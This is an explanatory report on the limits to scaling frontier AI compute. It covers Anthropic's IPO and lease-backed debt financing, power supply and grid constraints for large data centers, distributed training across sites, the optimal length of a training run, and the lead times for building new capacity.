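A developer that wants to grow faster than its revenue allows has to raise money from investors. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale came to about $81 billion, enough to pay for two years of compute at the third-quarter rate. If compute spending keeps growing 4× a year, the same sum would last less than one year without revenue.

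The offering matters more for the money it lets Anthropic raise later. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so at that price it could raise another $17 billion by selling 1% of the company. How much it can raise this way depends on the share price. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), and were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

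### How Anthropic borrowed against its future payments

In November 2025, a year before the offering and with annualised revenue still below $9 billion, Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, which meant Anthropic did not have to pay for the equipment up front. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and $15.2 billion for the data centers that will hold them.

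The chip deal relies on AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction. It borrows from investors, including funds managed by Apollo and Blackstone and several global banks, to buy the TPU racks. It then leases the racks to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the racks. The investors provide the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the debt never gets far ahead of the hardware that secures it. They should have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

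Lenders still had to judge whether a young company would pay for five years. Broadcom, which gains from every TPU sale, agreed to cover part of their losses if it did not. The debt has three layers, called tranches, with different protection:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
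| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from a sale would go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom would cover whatever they were still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B investors would get only what remained. If the whole $34.5 billion were still outstanding, the racks would have to sell for more than $30 billion, or 87% of the debt, before the B investors received anything from the sale.

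The B investors ask for 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Hutcheson treats that as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because A2 investors also benefit from being repaid first. The guarantee probably affected the size of the deal as well as its price, since investors put up only $4.5 billion without it.

Data centers at five sites use a similar structure. At each site, a separate project company borrows the construction money, owns the building and rents it to Fluidstack, a data-center operator, which provides the space to Anthropic. The sites will have 1.43 GW of IT power in total. Google has agreed to cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

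Lake Mariner, a 378 MW site that TeraWulf is building with $3.2 billion of debt, shows how the parties divide the risk. TeraWulf has committed to finishing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it receives it, under a ten-year lease, and Google's guarantee takes effect when that lease begins. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. In return, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares. Investors still charge 7.75% interest on the debt, which Hutcheson thinks reflects possible construction delays and the limits of the guarantee.

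Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic and its partners arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged to $47 billion a year in May. If lenders accepted the risk then, they should be more willing to accept it now that the company is five times as large.

Microsoft's results also suggest that equipment and buildings are arriving more slowly than the company can pay for them. It spent $45.2 billion on capex in the third quarter, about $5 billion less than analysts had expected, even though its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. She attributed part of the spending planned for 2026 to deliveries that had slipped from earlier periods.

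### Where the lending could fail

Hutcheson's case study covers successful deals by a company with one of the fastest revenue increases in history. A developer with weaker sales might not find a company like Broadcom to guarantee its debt. Anthropic itself has to keep growing to support the next round of financing. If its lease payments repay the $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years at about 6% interest, they come to roughly $8 billion a year. That is almost as much as Anthropic's entire annualised revenue when it announced the plan, and about a sixth of the May figure.

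Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first transaction of a platform that should finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 GW of systems would require about $690 billion of debt. Repaying it on the same terms would take around $160 billion a year, about 50% more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in August. Their revenue could soon reach the level needed if it kept growing at recent rates, but Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, and lease payments would not fall if sales were lower than expected.

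Guarantees also transfer risk, much of it to companies that would already be losing business if Anthropic failed. Broadcom would have to pay investors just as it lost one of the main users of the chips it supplies. Google would face claims for rent at several sites while losing a large cloud customer and much of the demand for its TPUs. Alphabet has ample cash to meet such claims, but it is already spending more than its operations bring in. Lenders who spread their money across Anthropic's chips, its data centers and Alphabet's bonds are less diversified than they might think, because Anthropic's failure could hurt all three investments.

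The collateral also loses value quickly. At the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, a chip is worth 20% of its original price after five years. If prices instead fall in line with recent improvements in price-performance, it is worth 14%. The hyperscalers have taken on more of this risk. About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% in the same quarter of 2025, according to Cailian Press's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Microsoft can start earning from these sooner than from land and buildings, but must also replace them sooner.

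If all the racks in the TPU deal arrived together, and Anthropic repaid a fifth of each tranche every year but defaulted after two years, it would still owe $18 billion to the A1 and A2 investors and $2.7 billion to the B investors. At the slower rate of depreciation, the racks would be worth about $18.1 billion, enough to repay the first group but leave almost nothing for the second. At the faster rate, they would be worth $15.5 billion, and Broadcom would owe $2.5 billion. A hurried sale of a gigawatt of specialised equipment, just after a leading developer had failed, would probably bring in much less.

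For now, scarcity is keeping old chips valuable. Their rents rose in 2026 even though newer chips were available, which makes them good collateral. But a fall in demand for AI would reduce developers' revenue and the resale value of their chips at the same time, so the collateral would protect lenders least when they most needed it.

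## Whether electricity supply limits training

AI developers also need enough electricity to run their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly New York State's peak demand. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. The actual draw was lower because chips don't always run at full power and buyers had not installed all of them. If 12–16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running, as Josh You estimated, they needed about 18–24 GW.

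Developers have usually trained each frontier model at a single site, so the size of their largest runs depends on how much power one site can get, as well as on the total supply.

### The largest sites

In November 2026 the AI data center with the most IT power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

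Epoch AI finds such sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, then estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, as it did for Huawei's site at Horinger. When it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it instead multiplies the number by the server power needed per chip, which is more reliable. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is 680 to 1,320 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A larger site could also be missing, since the database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

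The ranking may also change when it includes cooling and electrical losses. By default, Epoch AI adds 20% for these at large cloud companies such as Amazon and 40% at other operators. With these defaults, Colossus 2 would need 1.32 GW in total and New Carlisle 1.24 GW.

Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. In June Epoch AI had expected New Carlisle to have 820,000 by then, despite a similar power supply, because its chips do less computation per watt. The estimate for Colossus 2 may be too high for the power now available there. If the site used Nvidia's GB200 chips, 946 MW would support 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the number Epoch AI had projected for July. That would put it only slightly ahead of Abilene and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, each of which Epoch AI expected to reach about 1 million by November.

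The record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024. The record for IT power has grown 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.4×, the same as the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI chips. The figures match partly because Epoch AI uses efficiency trends to estimate the computing capacity of some sites from their power.

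Known plans for 2028 fall short of the power trend. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present level, it would reach about 3.6 GW by May 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW. Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has started, and companies have taken some sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so a larger site could still be operating by then if construction starts soon.

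### What one run could need in 2030

The largest training run of 2030 will probably draw 4–16 GW, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI. The forecast starts from the growth of training compute and allows for two trends that reduce the power a run needs:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

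Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing 4–5× a year and the leading chips to keep becoming 1.4× as energy-efficient each year. Run length had grown 1.26–1.5× a year, but the forecast assumes only 1.1–1.2× because developers want to release models often. At the middle of each range, power grows 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8× a year. The white paper forecasts growth of 2.2–2.9× a year, and the power of the largest runs had previously grown at the low end of that range. A run on 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW on average. If the largest run in mid-2025 drew that much, four and a half years of growth at the forecast rates would bring it to 4.5–16 GW.

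The main uncertainty is how developers will respond if they can't lengthen their training runs. They could keep compute growing at the same rate by building larger clusters, which would take more power, or accept slower growth. The forecast also leaves out supply limits, so it describes how much power developers would want if the trends continued.

So far, OpenAI is behind the forecast growth of 2.2–2.9× a year. The 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips that reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra would need about 210 MW of IT power, compared with 142 MW for 100,000 H100s. At the forecast rate, 142 MW would have grown to 360–490 MW between the releases of Grok 4 and Astra. But if OpenAI trains its next model on 400,000 chips of the same kind, it will need about 840 MW, slightly more than the whole Abilene site now has. A run of that size in mid-2027 would put OpenAI back within the forecast.

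A training run of several gigawatts would use only a small part of the AI industry's power, because several companies want to train models and all of them also need power to run experiments and serve users. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI could plausibly use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, and more than 50 GW in the United States, or nearly 5% of the country's generating capacity. That estimate now looks low, since growth of only 35% a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025 would reach 100 GW by the end of 2029. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centers in the United States alone could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

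Electricity consumption by all data centers, including those that do no AI work, grew 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity demand as a whole, according to International Energy Agency findings cited in The Machine Behind AI's *Power Generation*. Kim, Farchi Behar and colleagues (2026) expect data centers to use nearly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, an average of 114 GW and about 3% of world demand. That share is small enough that the world could supply the energy, but delivering a gigawatt to a particular place within a year or two is harder.

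### Where more power could come from

A data center normally buys its electricity from the grid. Before connecting a large new customer, the utility and the grid operator must check that power plants and lines can serve it even when other customers' demand peaks. Rabobank puts the wait for a connection in the United States at 36 to 84 months, while the data center takes 12 to 24 months to build.

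The queue exaggerates demand. By December 2025, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests from large customers for about 226 GW, up from 63 GW a year earlier, and 73% of the requests were for data centers, according to Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025). If data centers also made up 73% of the gigawatts requested, they accounted for about 165 GW, more than five times what all the world's AI chips needed at the time. Developers will not build most of that soon, but ERCOT still has to study the requests, and speculative projects can delay serious ones.

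New power plants will not shorten the wait much this decade. In a scenario with high demand from data centers, Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) finds that little new generation starts operating by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run more. By 2035 companies have had time to build, and prices determine whether they build mainly solar and wind or mainly gas.

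Solar power has grown faster than other sources in some places. In Texas its maximum output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. Because all these panels produce power at the same time of day, the price of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of the price in the most expensive hour. A data center that runs all night also needs another source or a great deal of storage.

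Many developers are therefore planning to generate power on site, or "behind the meter". Rabobank counts more than 130 GW of such projects for planned American data centers, over 80% of it from gas. How soon a project can start depends on its equipment. Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, can arrive in 90 days, while the largest gas turbines take three to seven years. xAI used smaller turbines to start up a 140 MW data center in 122 days.

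On-site generation is harder at the largest sites. A gigawatt of gas generation needs a large pipeline, and in October 2025 Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* found no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Most developers use their own generators to start early and intend to connect to the grid later. Some have little choice, because utilities increasingly require the largest cloud companies to supply their own power or sign a firm supply contract before connecting to the grid, according to the University of Houston.

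Nobody knows how many of these projects companies will finish. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 40 GW of on-site power at American data centers by 2028. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* contrasts this forecast with the view of Tim Hade, an executive at the energy company Voltus, who considers the timeline a fantasy and expects batteries and flexible demand to matter more over the next three to five years. Voltus sells such flexibility, so Hade has a commercial interest in this prediction, but some caution about the proposals is still reasonable. Latitude Media reports that Fermi, a startup planning one of the country's largest gas plants for an AI campus in Texas, lost a third of its share value in a day in December 2025 after a prospective tenant withdrew $150 million of construction funding.

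Flexible demand could free a large amount of power without new plants. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of extreme demand, often in a heat wave or a cold spell, so much of it is partly idle the rest of the year. Norris and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers that agreed to cut their use during the worst hours. The cuts would amount to 0.25% of the data centers' annual consumption, or about 22 hours' worth. Batteries run down after a few hours, so they are better suited to covering these peaks than to replacing a power plant.

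Data centers don't already do this, even though the lost computation looks trivial. Ostrovsky points to technical problems that developers have not yet solved. Operators also can't choose the hours, so a grid emergency could interrupt a training run across tens of thousands of chips or force a cloud company to turn away customers when they need the service.

### Whether builders can pay their way out

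Many people in the energy and AI industries think power is the main limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. The World Economic Forum (2026) called it the biggest constraint on the expansion of AI use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. John Ketchum, who runs the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

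In December 2025, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued against a power limit in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* According to Ostrovsky, the main argument is that energy costs little compared with the hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford whatever power is available soonest, even if it is expensive.

At Rabobank's prices, on-site power costs $100–165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90–95 from the grid. A site with 1 GW of IT power that needs 1.2 GW in total would use up to 10.5 million megawatt-hours a year, so generating its own power would cost roughly $50 million to $790 million more. The same site could hold GB200 chips equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts the rent for one H100 at $15,000 a year, so the chips would bring in about $18 billion a year. Even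 at the highest price, the extra cost of a year of on-site power equals only about 16 days' rent, so it is worth paying if it lets the owner open a few months earlier.

This calculation shows that high electricity prices won't stop AI developers, but not that they can get the equipment. If every manufacturer of large turbines is booked for years, a higher bid mostly moves one buyer ahead of another. Builders as a group can get power sooner only by using other equipment, such as fuel cells and small turbines, by drawing more power from existing plants, or by paying manufacturers enough to expand. The disagreement is therefore about how much capacity these alternatives can add in two or three years.

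In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling and losses, by July 2026. As one indication of how construction has gone, the table compares the forecast dates with IT power in November 2026 and with a range for total power, which adds 20–40% to IT power. Prometheus and Microsoft's Fayetteville site ranked below Abilene that month, so Abilene's figures are upper limits for both.

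| Site | Month expected to pass 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 | Whole site, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.2–1.5 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1.1–1.3 GW |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | at most 824 MW | at most 1.0–1.2 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | at most 824 MW | at most 1.0–1.2 GW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW |

Only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had clearly passed 1 GW by November, and Colossus 2 did so late. In April it had the equivalent of 560,000 H100s, which would need less than 0.7 GW with GB200 chips. The delays lasted months rather than years, and they could have come from chips, cooling or construction as easily as from power. Meanwhile, the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months.

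A local power limit at Abilene changed where OpenAI built and probably delayed the company, but it could still add capacity elsewhere. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that the site could grow to 20 buildings, but the grid operator could supply only eight of them at first, according to The Information. OpenAI looked for more sites in states such as Wisconsin and Michigan. Abilene is also still growing, and Epoch AI expects an expansion there for Microsoft to reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027.

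The market for chips also suggests that power was not the tightest limit in 2026. If developers had lacked the power to run the chips they owned, they would have had good reason to delay new orders. Instead, memory makers were sold out and customers offered to pay for new production lines. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers order chips long before they need them and may expect the power to be available in time.

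### Household bills and local pollution

Developers can afford expensive power, but other customers on the same grid may have to pay more too. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, forecasts peak demand about two years ahead and holds an annual auction to secure enough power plants to meet it. The auction pays generators to be available, and PJM's customers bear the cost, which SemiAnalysis puts at $16 billion for 2025–26. A forecast of many new data centers can therefore raise bills before any of them are built.

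Wholesale prices in the region were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centers but relies less on forecasts. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) concludes from such regional differences that the problem is the rules for paying generators, not the data centers. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study supports part of this argument, finding that states where demand grew faster tended to have lower average retail prices, probably because more customers shared the grid's fixed costs. That relationship can reverse once spare capacity is gone and utilities have to build more.

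Politicians have responded by trying to shift the cost to technology companies. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reported that in January 2026 President Trump and several Northeastern governors were preparing to push for an emergency auction that would make these companies pay for new power plants. Most AI developers could afford this because electricity is a small share of their spending.

Air pollution is a harder problem to solve with money. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines for the first Colossus, reportedly without pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Because of this pollution, gas turbines, the fastest way to get power without the grid, are also among the most likely to provoke local opposition, which can delay a site even when the developer has the money,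 chips and a source of power.

### The war in Iran

After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This cut off about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. Gas prices rose about 70% in Europe and Asia, which provided a test of the argument about cost.

American gas prices had barely moved by early April 2026, when Josh You examined the effects of the Iran war for Epoch AI. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already full before the war, so foreign buyers could not bid up the domestic price. By contrast, The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026) warned that the largest cloud companies were exposed to the war because gas supplies about 40% of the electricity that American data centers use.

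Data centers elsewhere face higher costs, but Josh You expected those already operating to keep running. Electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, a fifteenth of the chip's rental revenue. Planned projects are more vulnerable, since a 10–20% increase in total costs could make some of them unprofitable. Chip factories can absorb higher electricity prices even more easily. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, and could withstand a doubling of the price.

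The war may do more damage by disrupting equipment supplies and threatening data centers than by raising gas prices. Every large data center needs transformers to lower the voltage from the power lines. The Asia Group, a consultancy, warned that the crisis was putting pressure on transformer makers in South Korea and Japan and on copper refiners in China. In the Gulf, Iranian attacks disrupted Amazon data centers, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI that its builders hope to expand to 5 GW. The Middle East Institute does not expect the Gulf states to abandon their plans, although the war has strained their budgets. Josh You doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers.

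### Spreading one run over many sites

A 10 GW training run would need more power than any single American plant can generate. The largest, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of about 7 GW, and the country's strongest transmission corridors carry 6–7 GW over long distances. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI worked out how a developer could divide such a run among many smaller sites.

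One hypothetical training network would put a data center beside each of 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 MW of unused capacity. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, produces 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when demand is very high. A ring of optical fibre 4,800 km long would connect the sites. Together, the data centers would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell chips and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4.

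Each site would keep a full copy of the model. At every training step, the sites would split a batch of text, and each would calculate parameter updates from its share. They would then exchange and combine these updates, so every copy received the same one. The method works only if the exchange is fast compared with the calculation.

Sevilla and Troynikov tested this for a model with 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. They estimated that a batch could contain about 1.1 billion tokens before further increases brought sharply diminishing returns. At that size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps, and finishing in 100 days would leave 4.8 seconds per step. They allowed a quarter of a second of each step, or about 5%, for the exchange.

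A signal in fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it needs 24 milliseconds to go around the 4,800 km ring. At 16 bits per parameter, the updates come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which a connection of 6 petabits a second can carry in 0.19 seconds. Each exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips waited idle during every exchange, the run would take only about five days longer.

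Such a connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but it would cost little compared with the rest of the project. Sevilla and Troynikov estimate $290 million for buying and installing the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

The power supply is the more doubtful part of the plan. Sevilla and Troynikov acknowledge that these particular plants probably could not supply so much capacity. Many of them sit idle because the grid needs them in reserve for peak demand, so the data centers would have to shut down during peaks or find another source of power. The developer would also need permits in many states, and a failure at any site or link could delay the others. Sevilla and Troynikov expect companies to prefer large single campuses while they can get the power,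 and to spread training runs across sites mainly at scales above 10 GW.

Developers already split training across locations over shorter distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. SemiAnalysis describes Google's plan to combine four campuses around Omaha, the farthest about 80 km away, into one training cluster of about a gigawatt.

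A newer method needs far less communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. Each group of chips trains on its own for many steps before sharing its progress, and the others can continue if one group fails. In a simulation with eight data centers, this reduced the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second. In real training runs, models trained this way scored an average of 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

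If the same saving applied to the 72-trillion-parameter model, each link would need about 25 terabits a second, an eighth of MAREA's capacity. This is a large extrapolation, because Google's test model was 6,000 times smaller and less frequent sharing may do more harm in a much larger run. But the result makes it less likely that the network will prevent a distributed run.

Spreading a training run over many sites eases only the limit on how much power a single site can get. The 23 sites would still need 10 GW between them, and developers would need many times that for other models, experiments and users. If utilities and builders could not expand the total supply quickly enough, a developer could use distributed training to draw on scattered spare capacity, but would still have to compete with everyone else for it.

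## Limits set by time: length of runs, construction and communication between chips

Some limits on training compute come from time, and more spending can't easily remove them. Developers can use more compute by training for longer on the same chips. Frontier runs have become about 1.4× longer each year, which accounted for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. This trend can't continue for many years, because a developer that starts a very long run commits itself to chips and methods that soon become outdated.

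### Why long runs stop paying

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best length for a run that has to end on a fixed date. Suppose that a developer's inputs (its chips, budget and methods) together improve at a steady rate g. A run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T then achieves:

total = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is what the inputs could achieve per year at time zero. Starting slightly later improves the inputs at a rate of g per year, but it shortens the run at a rate of 1/(T − S) per year. The total is largest when the two rates are equal:

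best length = T − S = 1/g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the inputs together improve 3.8× a year, g is ln 3.8, or 1.34, and the best length is 0.75 years, or nine months.

An 18-month run with the same deadline as a nine-month run would have to start nine months earlier, with inputs 2.7 times worse, and would achieve 26% less. A three-month run would achieve 35% less than the nine-month run, so a developer that triples the length of its runs from three months to nine gains only about 50%.

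Which improvements to include in g depends on what the developer can change during the run. The 2022 calculation assumed that chips improved 1.3× a year, budgets 2.8× and methods 1.7×:

| What improves while the developer waits | Can it add chips during the run? | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | no | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | no | 1.2 years |
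| Chips, budgets and methods | yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | no | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and methods | no | 6.5 months |

If a developer can add chips as money arrives, a growing budget alone gives it no reason to delay a training run. The prospect of better methods does give it a reason, because it may be unable to change the training recipe halfway through. A growing budget then strengthens the case for waiting, since the cluster is small in the early months and the developer loses little computing time by skipping them. However, a commenter on *The longest training run* pointed out that developers regularly save a run's progress and can resume it with improved methods.

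In a 2025 update, Epoch AI used a faster rate of progress in methods, 3× a year, and 1.35× a year for chips. It left out budget growth because developers can add chips during a run, and estimated that the best run lasts 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1–14.2). But the table shows that growing budgets still shorten the best run when methods improve too. With the newer rates and budgets growing 2–3.5× a year, the formula for that case gives only six to seven months.

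If runs keep lengthening 1.4× a year, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, although the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead assumes a limit of one year and projects that runs will reach it around March 2029. It also estimates that training compute, which had grown 4.8× a year, would have grown 3.2× a year (90% interval 2.3–4.3×) if every run had lasted equally long. Over three years, compute would grow 111-fold at the first rate and 33-fold at the second. Once runs stop lengthening, developers could make up the loss by expanding their clusters faster, but each run would then use a larger share of the world's chips.

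But developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from a 2023 Epoch AI mentorship programme for Harvard students, compared the theory with 95 past runs. The longest had taken six months, within most of the proposed limits. But the average run used a type of chip that was already 2.5 years old and delivered about half as much compute per dollar as the best available. New chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer that waits two months usually gets nothing better. An Epoch AI researcher replied that the theory still gives a sensible upper bound, but agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late.

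OpenAI's training runs may already have stopped getting longer. GPT-6 Astra reportedly trained for three to four months, hardly longer than GPT-4. This makes sense for a company that rents most of its chips and uses only a small share of them for any one run, because it can wait for better methods and then train briefly on more chips. If other developers do the same, the slowdown in training compute growth that Epoch AI expected around 2027 has already begun, while runs are still well short of nine months.

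### How long large sites take to build

Once training runs stop getting longer, compute can keep growing at the same rate only if clusters grow faster, and clusters take time to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years. Individual sites range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

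Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction and stops when the whole site can draw 1 GW. It normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing. Images and permits appear irregularly, so the dates are approximate.

xAI had the most ambitious schedule, aiming to bring Colossus 2 to 1 GW in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). The earliest entry for the site in Epoch AI's data is from February 2025, and the site passed 1 GW sometime between April and November 2026. It therefore took between 13 and 20 months, which is late by xAI's standard but still faster than average.

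Many other projects are behind schedule. In *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, Sims (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the AI data centers planned for the United States in 2026 to open late or not at all. Companies had scheduled at least 16 GW for that year but were building only about 5 GW of it, even though construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. For 2027 they had scheduled more than 25 GW and were building less than 10 GW.

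Nearly 40% of data centre projects were late, according to a satellite analysis for the Financial Times cited in InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026). Construction executives at sites linked to OpenAI blamed a shortage of workers, especially electricians and pipe fitters. Competition for these workers had raised labour costs by as much as 30%.

Electrical equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. Zhou, in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages, half planned data centers delayed*, reports that delivery of transformers now takes up to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. The average wait for large transformers is shorter, at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, according to a survey cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Developers have responded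 by ordering equipment before a project has a customer. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. Ordering early saves time, but the buyer risks paying for equipment it won't need.

So far these delays have not stopped the largest sites from growing quickly, but Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be 2.5 times the present capacity of Colossus 2 after 14 months, or growth of about 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× since 2024. Because large sites take about two years to build, today's construction shows roughly how large a cluster developers can have in early 2028.

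### Whether longer waits will slow investment

Long construction times could also make investors more cautious. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made this argument in September 2025 in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Nobody knows how much money a far larger model would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They would rather fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund another. How often they can decide depends on the lead time, the period between planning a project and deploying the model. Lead times grow with the size of the investment because larger projects need slower kinds of construction:

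| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Expanding a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

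Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for longer lead times, they expected one around 2035.

The five-year difference depends on delays accumulating as a developer grows. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 tenfold increases, so one extra year per tenfold increase would add about two years. Edelman and Ho thought the effect could plausibly be half as large as they estimated. They also applied the effect to a developer's whole stock of compute. They expected that training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of that stock.

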